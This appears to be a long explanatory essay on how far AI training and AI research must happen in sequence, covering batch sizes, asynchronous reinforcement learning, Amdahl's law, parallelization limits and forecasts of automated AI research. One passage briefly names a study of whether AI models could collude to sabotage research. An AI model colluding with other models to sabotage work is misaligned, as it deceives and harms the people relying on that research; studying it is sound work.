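Here ΔL_max is the progress from an infinitely large batch, and b_noise measures how noisy the gradient is. When the batch size b equals b_noise, an update makes half the maximum progress. A batch four times as large makes 80% of it, so four times as much computation yields 1.6 times as much progress. The study found that the noise predicts the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten, across tasks whose critical batch sizes ranged from 20 examples to over 10 million.

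Models that predict well need larger batches, because it takes more text to detect their remaining errors. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore assumed that the critical batch size would grow with the cube root of the number of parameters.

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters at many batch sizes to measure the critical batch size, which they defined as the point where training needs 20% more updates than perfect scaling would predict. It grew roughly as the amount of training text to the power 0.47, and hardly changed with model size when the amount of text stayed the same.

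When Epoch AI put this faster growth into its simulation, the point where utilization starts to fall rose from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^30 FLOP. This is a long extrapolation, because Zhang and colleagues trained on at most about 25 billion tokens, while a dense model with a trillion parameters would use 20 trillion. For that run, their formula gives a critical batch size of 32 million tokens with the constant Epoch AI uses and 41 million with the constant in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025).

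Under an even more optimistic assumption, based on results from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate the latency wall at 3 × 10^36 FLOP. A run that size would use more energy than the world consumes in a year.

### From the 2024 forecast to larger batches

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It compared the limits from electricity, chip production, data and latency, and concluded that runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be possible by then. Electricity would run short first, then chips. Latency would be a "distant constraint", capping runs at between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP.

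That estimate used batches of 60 million tokens, a rumored figure for GPT-4, but assumed much longer delays than the nine-microsecond calculation. In very large clusters the exchanges have to cross between servers, and Epoch AI expected this to take 290 to 440 microseconds per layer for each update, instead of 36. Even at 440 microseconds, the trillion-parameter model would need only about five hours.

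Two kinds of progress, the first in hardware, have since made the latency wall look more distant. Epoch AI suggested connecting chips closely in larger groups to address the problem. Nvidia's fastest connection has gone from joining eight chips in a server to joining 72 in a rack, so more of the communication between chips can stay within a group.

The other is in optimizers. The standard one, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately. Muon and SOAP treat each matrix of parameters as a whole and account for how its rows and columns vary together. In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought it unclear whether methods of this general kind would ever be practical for the largest runs.

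Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, tested the optimizers Muon and SOAP at Nvidia on models with up to 72 billion parameters. Training with both stayed stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse as batches grew. When they trained a 30-billion-parameter model with Muon on 3 trillion tokens, tripling the batch from 25 million to 75 million tokens lowered its average score on coding tests only from 62.2% to 61.9%. The formula from Zhang and colleagues, who used an optimizer of the AdamW family, gives a critical batch size of only 13 to 17 million tokens for that much text.

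The table shows what larger batches do to the minimum time for the dense trillion-parameter model, with 120 layers and nine microseconds per multiplication.

| Batch size (tokens) | Number of updates | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 5 million | 6 hours |
| 32 million | 625,000 | 45 minutes |
| 100 million | 200,000 | 14 minutes |

The last row is less certain for a dense model, because Khona and colleagues used their largest batches on mixture-of-experts models. If each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, each expert processes about 3% of the batch, so only the shared parts of the model, which hold a minority of the parameters, process the full 100 million tokens.

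Developers can also change the batch size during a run. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, found that the critical batch size changes during training. By starting with small batches and increasing them later, they trained a one-billion-parameter model to a slightly better result with 43% fewer updates.

Better updates can help even where larger batches no longer do. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) tested the Gauss-Newton method, which uses much fuller information about how the slope of the error changes with the parameters. With batches already so large that increasing them would not have helped, it reached a target error in 54 updates, against 292 for SOAP. This shows how far the number of updates could still fall. The method is not ready for large models, though, because each update took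 a lot of extra computation and the models tested had at most 150 million parameters.

### Waiting for an attempt to finish

A three-month pretraining run with 5 million updates makes one every 1.6 seconds, and the text for the next update is ready in advance. Developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a test or another model grades the attempt, and an update makes the behavior in successful attempts more likely. Each of these updates has to wait until the attempts it uses are over.

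Attempts used to be short, such as the solution to a math problem. Developers now also train models as agents that work for hours, running programs and reading the results before deciding what to do next. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how long attempts took when the Chinese company Alibaba trained models to write whole software projects from a description. Attempts by a 122-billion-parameter model took 1.93 hours on average. The model tried each task 16 times so that the method could compare the attempts, and the slowest of the 16 took 2.96 hours on average. With a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, the slowest attempt took at least four hours on 61% of the tasks, even though the system cut attempts off at a time limit.

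In the simplest arrangement, every update waits for the slowest attempt in the batch. *Heddle* (2026) reports that in a coding task the slowest attempt took more than four times as long as the median. *WAR* (2026) cites a case where the longest response was tens of times as long as the median. Adding chips lets the model make more attempts at once, but it doesn't shorten the longest one.

Many developers therefore no longer wait for every attempt to finish before updating the model. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which one group of chips makes attempts continuously while another updates the model whenever enough attempts have finished. This keeps chips busy, but the model learns from attempts made by an older version of itself. How fast training can go depends on how much this mismatch affects learning.

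Suppose an attempt takes τ hours and training still works with attempts that began k updates ago. Updates can then follow one another every τ / k hours, and n updates take at least

n × τ / k

A training run with 1,000 updates and four-hour attempts takes 4,000 hours, or five and a half months, if the developer waits for every attempt. If training tolerates a lag of four updates, the minimum falls to six weeks, and with a lag of eight it falls to three weeks.

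Training already works with lags of that size. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 6,000 updates at a lag of about four, raising its average score on two sets of competition math problems from 21.7% to 33.7%. A 30-billion-parameter model trained stably for 1,450 updates at a lag of eight. The method makes one attempt per task and compares it with the batch average, so no attempt waits for others at the same task. It also discards an attempt if the model has changed too much since making it. With the same data and lag, the method came within half a percentage point of one that makes several attempts per task.

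Without such corrections, old attempts can ruin training. According to *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), an AI agent spent ten days reproducing a result from *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). At two model sizes, training collapsed once the lag passed a threshold, but it stayed stable when the agent weighted the old attempts according to how likely the current model was to act the same way. Some methods may be less sensitive to lag. *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that asynchrony does almost no harm to evolution strategies, which try random changes to the parameters and move toward the ones that score well.

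Better scheduling also helps. In the Alibaba experiments with the 2.4-trillion-parameter model, 48 updates took 135 hours when Wang and colleagues permanently assigned some chips to making attempts and the rest to training. The same number of updates took 91 hours when all the chips switched between the two tasks together, and 75 hours when chips moved to training gradually as attempts finished. The gradual switch saved fairly little extra time, probably because so many attempts ran close to the time limit that few chips became free early.

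The 48 updates took 75 hours, or 94 minutes each, more than 3,000 times as long as an update in the pretraining example. The run was still short because it needed so few updates. Each update used 512 attempts with the smaller model's settings, and the 48 together raised the larger model's score on a test of the same kind of task from 52.5% to 58.5%.

### Making each attempt faster

An attempt takes time partly because language models write one token at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. Extra chips can therefore serve more users at once, but they can't make a single answer appear much sooner. An older post, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, estimates the speed for a model with 100 layers and two multiplications in each. A multiplication that uses the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds, so a token takes 20 milliseconds and the model writes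 50 tokens per second. At that speed, an agent would need more than an hour to write 200,000 tokens one after another.

This speed depends on cost as well as physics. Ignoring the time chips need to communicate, the same model could write about 1,100 tokens per second if each multiplication took the chip's minimum of 4.5 microseconds, but most of the chip's capacity would go unused. Special hardware makes it more attractive to trade capacity for speed. The American company Cerebras, which builds chips the size of a silicon wafer, has run large models at more than 1,000 tokens per second. At that speed, the 200,000 tokens take a little over three minutes.

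Amdahl's law also limits how much faster writing can shorten an agent's attempt. If an agent spends two hours of a three-hour attempt writing and one hour waiting for programs to run, writing 20 times as fast cuts the attempt to 66 minutes.

The wait would grow if developers trained models on longer tasks. If each attempt took a week, even 48 updates would take 48 weeks for a developer who waits for each one, or six weeks at a lag of eight updates. Wang and colleagues reduce the problem by grading unfinished work when an attempt reaches its time limit. A half-built software project can be graded this way. If only the final outcome shows whether the work was good, a developer would have to accept the wait or train on shorter tasks and see whether the skills carry over.

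## How much of AI research has to happen in sequence?

Before a large training run, a developer's researchers have to work out what to train and how, mostly by experiment. A single line of experiments is almost entirely sequential, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. But a company can run many lines at once, and researchers disagree about how much that helps.

### The steps of a research cycle

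A research cycle starts with an idea, such as a new optimizer or a different way of filtering the training text. Somebody writes the code, tests the idea on a small model and studies the result. If it looks good, the team repeats the test on larger models, because a change that helps a small model can be useless or harmful in a big one. The ideas that still work go into the next full training run, together with those of other teams.

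Few steps within a research cycle can overlap. A researcher can't analyze a result that doesn't exist yet, and a large experiment wastes chips if a small one would have shown that the idea fails. A team can save some time by stopping a bad run early or writing the next experiment's code while the current one runs. Separate cycles can overlap much more. Two people can test different ideas in the same week, and they have to wait for each other only if one idea builds on the other or when the team checks that both work in the same model.

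Suppose a laboratory tests 100 ideas for three days each, puts the best ten through two-week experiments and then decides what to try next. With enough chips, each round takes 17 days, whether it starts with 100 ideas or 10,000. The laboratory can therefore complete about 21 rounds a year, and extra chips only let it test more ideas in each one.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes day-to-day research as largely a chain of decisions about the next step. Between rare breakthroughs, people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) lists six kinds of work in AI research: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analyzing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work. AI systems that think faster than people could speed up most of this work, but the time an experiment takes to run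 depends mainly on the chips.

### What limits small and large experiments

The researchers Forethought interviewed in March 2024 said that writing the code takes up most of the time in a small experiment, while a large one is held up by the run itself and the wait for enough free chips. Bugs matter less in large runs, because teams usually find them at small scale first.

Faster coding would let a laboratory run many more small experiments, but it is unclear how far these can replace large ones. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. A team that experimented only on models that small might never have learned that the method was worth using.

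Each researcher then estimated what would change if 30 copies of every employee worked at 30 times human speed.

| | Speed-up of one past project | Time needed for progress that would normally take longer |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 |
| Researcher 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years in 18 months |
| Researcher 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 60 years in 3 |
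| Researcher 4 | 10 times | 3 years in under 4 months; 10 years in 3 or 4 |
| Researcher 5 | no estimate | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 |

Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to take under four months, followed by a slowdown in which the next seven years' worth would take about three years. Researcher 1 expected the speed-up to grow slowly, from 1.5 times over a short period to 3 times over a long one.

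We can use Amdahl's law to work out how much waiting these answers imply. If thinking becomes 30 times as fast and nothing else changes, research as a whole goes twice as fast when waiting takes 48% of the original time, and 20 times as fast only when waiting takes less than 2%. But the researchers also counted gains that this calculation leaves out, mainly from choosing experiments better, and they disagreed most about these. Researcher 5 thought that allocating people and chips better would speed up a project by 5%, while Researcher 3 thought it could make one 10 to 100 times as fast. There were only five interviewees, all from Forethought's professional contacts, so the range is better evidence of disagreement than of the true speed-up.

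The interviews took place before AI agents could do much research work. By mid-2026, Anthropic reported that writing code and running experiments took its staff almost no time, though they still used compute. *SplatLab* (2026) describes a system that automates research in one branch of computer vision, the reconstruction of three-dimensional scenes from photographs. The system reads papers, reproduces a result, improves on it and writes up the work within days, while a graduate student would need months. Its rate of discovery now depends on how many experiments the chips can process. This fits the pattern from the interviews, in which faster coding removes the main delay in small experiments and leaves the time they take to run on the chips.

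### A penalty for crowded research

Economists usually model crowding with an exponent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this equation for the growth rate of technology:

growth rate = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances, and α is a constant. The exponent λ sets the parallelization penalty, and it would be 1 if doubling the researchers doubled the pace. With λ = 0.75, the value used in that paper, 50 times as many researchers increase the pace about 19-fold. With a harsh penalty, λ = 0.4, they increase it about fivefold.

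Parallel research faces a penalty partly because researchers duplicate each other's work. One of Forethought's interviewees also worried that engineers might create more work for each other through code review. Picking the best of many ideas has diminishing returns too. If the value of ideas follows a power law, in which a few are worth far more than the rest, the best of N ideas is worth roughly N^(1/k) times as much as a typical one, where k is larger when big successes are rarer. With k = 2, a hundred times as many ideas make the best one about ten times as valuable, which is the same penalty as λ = 0.5.

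In this model, enough researchers can reach any speed, however large the penalty for working in parallel. At λ = 0.4, going ten times as fast takes 316 times as many researchers, and going a hundred times as fast takes 100,000 times as many. The human workforce could never grow that much, but the number of copies of an AI system might. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) therefore includes diminishing returns to parallel labor among the main parameters of its model. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software ever faster on a fixed stock of chips.

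The exponent λ may fall as the number of researchers grows. A note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which credits the point to Phil Trammell, suggests that a growing population of AI researchers would first take the tasks that are easiest to divide, so each additional researcher would face work that is harder to divide.

### Trammell's ceiling

Trammell developed the idea in a July 2026 paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. He replaces the number of researchers with effective research, which is the smaller of raw research input and "parallelization technology". Raw research input is the available workers and chips. Parallelization technology is his term for whatever allows people or AI systems to divide work, do it side by side and combine the results. When parallelization technology is the smaller, adding researchers does not increase effective research.

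In his robot factory example, engineers have to test one improvement before they start on the next. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many at once, which makes it a parallelization technology. Anthropic's agent teams are another example, since they coordinate many AI agents so that one project can use more compute.

Trammell sees two bottlenecks in AI research. One is the time taken by experimental steps that must happen in sequence, which only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten. The other is that researchers have to coordinate their thinking. A million AI researchers are useful only if they make different plans, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Copies of one model currently do this poorly because they have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics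 than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

Running every possible experiment at once would not remove the need to do some research in sequence. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Trammell calculates that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that could store them all.

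What happens after AI takes over research then depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. Suppose the growth rate of technology is proportional to (E / A)^λ, where E is effective research and A is the technological frontier, with λ at 0.5. By the time the frontier has advanced 16-fold, better algorithms let the same chips do 64 times as much research. If the two limits on effective research start out equal, Trammell's three cases look like this:

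| How parallelization technology improves | Its growth | Growth of effective research | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as research inputs | 64-fold | 64-fold | 2 times as fast |
| Faster than the frontier, slower than research inputs | 32-fold | 32-fold | 1.4 times as fast |
| As fast as the frontier | 16-fold | 16-fold | unchanged |

Progress keeps accelerating, as the standard models predict, if parallelization technology keeps up with research inputs. If it improves somewhat more slowly, progress still accelerates but takes longer to do so. If it improves only as fast as frontier technology, technology grows exponentially at a steady rate. Automation may have raised that rate once, but nothing raises it further.

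Economists usually ask whether algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown. If they have, economists infer that AI systems that do research on their own algorithms could set off an explosion. Trammell thinks this condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient, and writes that no growth model or AI forecast has included parallelization technology. His point is relevant to work such as *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which simulates an economy that automates all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years, and bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough.

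### How to measure the ceiling

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time. Researchers could then see when extra agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools let larger groups work well together. The time is fixed because progress on a problem also slows as the easy improvements run out, and a long record of past research mixes that slowdown with the effect of crowding.

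His example of a suitable problem is NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible to a fixed level of accuracy. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the time on eight H100 chips fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025, and to 2 minutes and 20 seconds later that year. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI agents can do, estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. That figure doesn't show whether spending the same money in a single week would have produced as much progress.

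Trammell's paper also suggests studying the record of past improvements. If they work independently of each other, different people could have found them at the same time, but if they work only in combination, people probably had to find them one after another.

A few experiments with AI agents come close to what Trammell has in mind. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), groups of agents act as simulated laboratories and read each other's papers. A single laboratory produced 40 papers in 50.6 hours for $92. Three laboratories working in parallel produced 40 papers each in 42 to 64 hours, for $280 in total, and reached the same levels of accuracy sooner, though they duplicated some of the work. Tripling the number of laboratories clearly sped up progress, but comparing one laboratory with three can't show when adding more would stop helping.

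*GitSwarm* (2026) describes larger groups of agents that share a code repository and work on research tasks for hours. Their results improved, but the study could not determine how much of the improvement came from building on earlier agents' discoveries, so the number of steps that had to happen in order is unknown.

### The slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and forecaster Eli Lifland ask how much slower research would go with worse workers, rather than how much faster it would go with better ones. They imagine three companies with the same total compute.

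| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | median or below | typical of a leading AI company | all world-class |
| Compute total | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |
| H100s per worker during that time | about 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

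AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose 200,000 AI workers think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they conclude that automated research should be at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp's, and their best guess is about 20 times.

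The companies' workforce sizes are meant to allow for crowding. SlowCorp has a fifth as many workers as NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many. If λ, the exponent on the number of workers, is 0.7 for the smaller companies and 0.3 for the largest, the effective workforce roughly triples from SlowCorp to NormalCorp and again from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp.

The argument assumes that slowing workers down and speeding them up have similar effects. Greenblatt and Lifland defend this by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones. The aliens would see our NormalCorp as an AutomatedCorp. We should expect to gain as much from moving to our own AutomatedCorp as the aliens would from moving to NormalCorp, unless we have a reason to think that returns to faster work run out at exactly human speed.

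Amdahl's law gives one way to tell the two situations apart. Suppose human researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for experiments. If they thought 50 times more slowly, a year's research would take 25.5 years, a slowdown of about 25-fold. If they thought 50 times faster, it would take just over six months, a speed-up of about twofold. If waiting took only 1% of their time, the effects would be closer to symmetric, with a slowdown of nearly 50-fold and a speed-up of 34-fold.

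In the case where people spend half their time waiting, the slow aliens would spend 98% of theirs thinking. A researcher could find out which case applies by keeping a diary of time spent thinking and waiting. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that experiments could break the symmetry, but doubt that anyone understands AI research well enough to break it without them. In the Forethought interviews, most of the researchers named experiment run time as the main constraint, and one described a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. This is weak evidence that people are not in the aliens' position. But a backlog shows only that chips are scarce, and better researchers might get more out of each chip.

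Companies also adapt to the mix of labor and compute they have. A company suddenly given 625,000 chips per worker for one week would hardly know how to use them, and couldn't complete a normal pretraining run. If it had always worked under those conditions, it would have developed highly parallel training and automatic design searches, and would be less far behind NormalCorp. By symmetry, AutomatedCorp would then gain less. Greenblatt and Lifland reply to a related worry, that today's companies have balanced labor and compute so well that more labor alone would add little. They point out that research compute grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025 without making labor or compute useless. But that growth took 13 years, and companies changed their methods during that time.

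Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well labor can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all research compute, they found that labor and compute were substitutes, so plentiful AI labor could make up for scarce chips. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the leading models the compute could support, they found that the two were complements, so a shortage of chips would hold research back even with plentiful AI labor. Data on four companies over eleven years can't settle which measure is right, because that depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments.

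AutomatedCorp's workers have 50 years to think, but their experiments still have to finish within one calendar year, because faster workers don't make chips faster. A run that takes a week feels like nearly a year to someone who thinks 50 times as fast. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore any advantage from 50 years of running time, and they expect experiments to need much less compute by then. A model about as good as GPT-4 might take 15,000 H100-hours to train. On 100 chips that takes six days, so a chain of 1,000 such runs, each building on the last, would take 17 years. On 10,000 chips, if the run still used them efficiently, it would take an hour and a half, and the chain would take two months.

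Only a limited number of the shorter experiments can run at once. If AutomatedCorp uses a fifth of its 10 million chips to run its workers, as Greenblatt and Lifland assume, the remaining 8 million can run 800 experiments of 10,000 chips at once, or one for every 250 workers. Those workers would have plenty of time to plan their experiment, so the value of the extra labor would depend on how much a better plan can improve it. If faster thinking were the only gain, a 20-fold speed-up would be possible only if waiting takes up no more than 3% of research time today.

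### Chains of insight

Some problems may have only one path to a solution, where each insight depends on understanding the one before. Adding researchers would then help little, however many chips they had. *The Novelty Bottleneck* applies this idea to science in general. If 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is a serial chain of new insights, then by Amdahl's law, AI that did all the routine work instantly would speed up science tenfold, and a century of biology would take ten years.

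That calculation depends on the 10%, which the paper assumes. The rest of the paper is about how much human effort a task needs when AI agents help with it. It divides the task into many decisions, a fixed share of which are new to the agent and need a human. These assumptions directly imply that human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. The simulations give the same result because they use the same rules. The paper says that it offers a framework and has not proved that human effort must grow this way.

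The model also doesn't show that insights come in sequence. It treats decisions as roughly independent, so different people can make them at the same time. The paper's own calculation for teams divides the work this way, and the only limit is the effort of coordinating people. For a task of 5,000 units, a team without AI does best with 100 people and finishes in 100 units of time. If AI makes each person ten times as productive, the best team has 18 people and finishes in 55. The team is much smaller, but the work is less than twice as fast because each person produces more output for the others to integrate. Trammell lists this coordination limit separately from serial depth. The claim that insights form a serial chain comes later, as an interpretation.

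Even if much of AI research has to happen in sequence, that limits how many workers are useful without limiting how fast each one thinks. *The Novelty Bottleneck* accepts this and estimates that an AI system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could complete a year of serial insight in a few days. AutomatedCorp has both more workers and faster ones, so it would still complete a long chain of reasoning, in which each step depends on the last, 50 times as fast. It would slow down wherever the next insight had to wait for an experiment.

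### Amdahl's law and AI 2027

Greenblatt and Lifland's guess of 20 is far below the highest speedup in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland and others published in April 2025. Its forecast starts with more than a century of research at human speed and shortens this to a few years by assuming that AI will make research 5 times as fast at first and eventually 2,000 times as fast.

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, argues in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that very large speed-ups in AI research are possible only if AI accelerates almost every part of the work. Companies have to collect data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and some of these jobs will be harder to automate than others. If there are 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI is no real help with ten of them, those ten make up at least 1% of the work. Research can then go at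 most 100 times as fast.

The scenario includes a response to this objection. It describes an AI system that is bad at carrying out experiments, which takes half of researchers' time, but very good at choosing them. Better choices could still more than double the pace of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* would treat this as one kind of work partly substituting for another. If AI does 99% of the tasks, the paper's formula limits the speedup to 100 times when tasks can't substitute for each other at all, and to 10,000 times when σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.5. Newman doubts that good choices can make up for so many different activities. He also thinks that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire late.

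In the comments under Newman's post, Greenblatt replied that the objection doesn't apply to the largest speed-ups. The scenario defines a "superhuman AI researcher" as a system that can do the whole job of the best human researcher, only faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Once such a system exists, AI can help with every activity. If it were only as good as people at Newman's ten activities but did them 30 times as fast, the ceiling would rise from 100 to 3,000. One of the scenario's authors agreed and said the forecast already allowed for such bottlenecks.

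Newman conceded that his use of Amdahl's law had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. He still expected a long period in which AI would be bad at some activities, and even many fast workers would be little use if they kept choosing poor experiments. His remaining objection is therefore about how long the superhuman researcher will take to arrive. Greenblatt agreed that compute shortages could be very important and thought the speed-ups in *AI 2027* were too high. He also thought *AI 2027* somewhat overestimated how long the research would take at human speed.

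Newman and Greenblatt both took part in the July 2025 workshop behind *When AI Builds AI*. Toner and colleagues report that participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress toward very advanced AI or a much earlier plateau. They warn that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the two groups start from different assumptions about how AI research works. METR researchers (2026) who co-wrote a paper on the economics of self-improving AI take a similar position. They list data, compute and experiments among the things that could stop an acceleration, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

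A forecast that assumes superhuman AI researchers can leave out delays caused by slow people, but not those caused by slow experiments. In the *AI 2027* forecast, the last stage, from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in every field, would take 95 years at human speed, four and a half months at 250 times that speed, and 17 days at 2,000 times. A chain of 20 one-day experiments, each depending on the one before, would take longer than those 17 days.

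## Do AI tools speed up research as a whole?

AI tools speed up research as a whole, but by much less than they speed up coding. Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024, but the best outside estimate is that its models now improve about twice as fast as before. Some of the time saved on coding is lost waiting for experiments and for other people. The amount of code also probably overstates the gain, since more code is not always more useful.

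### A game about future tools

In March 2026 METR described a two-hour game in which one manager and two researchers pretended to have far better AI than anyone had at the time. Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher who ran it, gave them imaginary agents with a time horizon of about 200 hours, meaning the agents would succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long. The best real systems had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Everything else stayed as it was in February 2026, so the players still had to email colleagues and wait for experiments to finish.

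The players simulated two working days, writing in a shared spreadsheet what they and their agents did each hour. Kwa decided how well the agents did on work that is hard to check. Afterwards most players guessed they had done one to two weeks of work in the two days, or 3 to 5 times as much as with the tools of February 2026. Kwa calculates that if a 17-fold longer time horizon makes people three times as fast, the speed-up is proportional to the time horizon to the power 0.39. Doubling the horizon would then make people about 30% faster.

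This is weak evidence. There were three players, nobody did any research, and Kwa warns that the players' optimism about how much they would finish may have inflated the guess. The players evaluate AI models rather than build them. More fundamentally, the game covered two days, so it couldn't include a two-week wait.

Tom Cunningham, one of the players, ran into waits anyway. He soon found that his progress depended on starting new runs and getting comments from other people. Kwa therefore sketched how a whole project might go with such tools, using the example of a paper on whether AI models could work together to sabotage research. The project takes about 42 days, but the agents work for only about 8 hours of that, not counting the time to run the tests. The long steps include:

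- 5 days to run the tests on public models
- 10 days waiting for an AI company to give access to an unreleased model, while other work continues
- 8 days of review inside METR, in two rounds
- 14 days for the AI company to review the findings before publication

Review alone takes 22 of the 42 days. Writing the code for the tests would have taken more than two weeks in 2024, and in the sketch an agent does it in three hours. If the other steps took as long as before, this would shorten the project from about 56 days to 42. Speeding up that one step more than a hundredfold would therefore make the whole project only 1.3 times as fast.

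Kwa doesn't expect real projects to look exactly like this. People would run several at once or use the waiting time to improve each one, and some organizations would be under heavy pressure to shorten their reviews. Running several projects at once would let a researcher finish more papers a year, but each paper would still take six weeks, and so would anything that had to build on it.

### Guessing the answer before it arrives

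Researchers can also start the next step before the previous one finishes. Kwa calls this speculative execution, a term from chip design, and expects it to take two forms. In one, a team starts long experiments before knowing whether the project will need them, which uses more computing power to save time. In the other, AI agents predict an experiment's result or a reviewer's comments, and the team carries on as if the prediction were right.

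Suppose each experiment takes a week and the choice of the next one depends on the result. A team that waits needs two weeks for two experiments. A team that guesses the first result and runs both at once needs one week if the guess is right and two if it is wrong. If 80% of the guesses are right, the average is 1.2 weeks, so the work goes 1.7 times as fast and uses 10% more experiments. If half are right, it goes 1.3 times as fast and uses 25% more.

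Cunningham imagined that every report would come with predictions of what particular colleagues would say about it, what a survey would find, how a model would score on a benchmark, and how people on Twitter would react. He could keep revising a report and send it out only when the real comments were likely to tell him something new. This would mean fewer rounds of review, but each round would take just as long.

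The method works worst on the experiments where it would help most, those that decide a project's direction, because their results tend to be surprising. If agents can predict a result reliably, the experiment was hardly worth running. Predictions also can't remove the need to wait for permission. In Kwa's sketch, an agent might guess every comment the AI company will make, but METR would still have to wait for the company to finish its review.

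### What eight times as much code is worth

A game can't measure how AI tools affect real work, so in July 2026 Kwa tried to infer this from Anthropic's code figures. He estimated researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the value of what a researcher gets done. He presents the result as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold uplift would be as useful as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour without AI, in meetings and thinking as well as coding.

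Kwa starts from a standard formula in economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = q_n^β × q_o^(1−β)

Y is the value of a researcher's output, q_n is the amount of code, q_o is the amount of everything else, and β is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI. If AI multiplies the amount of code by M and changes nothing else, q_o cancels out when we divide the new output by the old, and the uplift is

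U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or 2.83. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and the uplift depends heavily on this choice. If researchers had spent 30% of their time coding, the uplift would be 1.9, and at 70% it would be 4.3.

The formula also assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. It sets σ, the elasticity of substitution, to 1, whereas Amdahl's law sets it to 0. The general version is

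U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here g is how many times as much code a researcher writes per hour of coding. It differs from M, which counts all the code, because researchers may change how many hours they spend coding. The table uses β = 0.5 and compares an eightfold gain in coding speed with an eightfold gain in total code.

| σ | Uplift if coding goes 8 times as fast | Uplift if total code rises 8-fold | Coding speed-up needed for 8-fold code | Share of time then spent coding |
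|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | impossible | none is enough | – |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.56 | 114 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.75 | 23 | 17% |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.83 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.91 | 4.8 | 83% |

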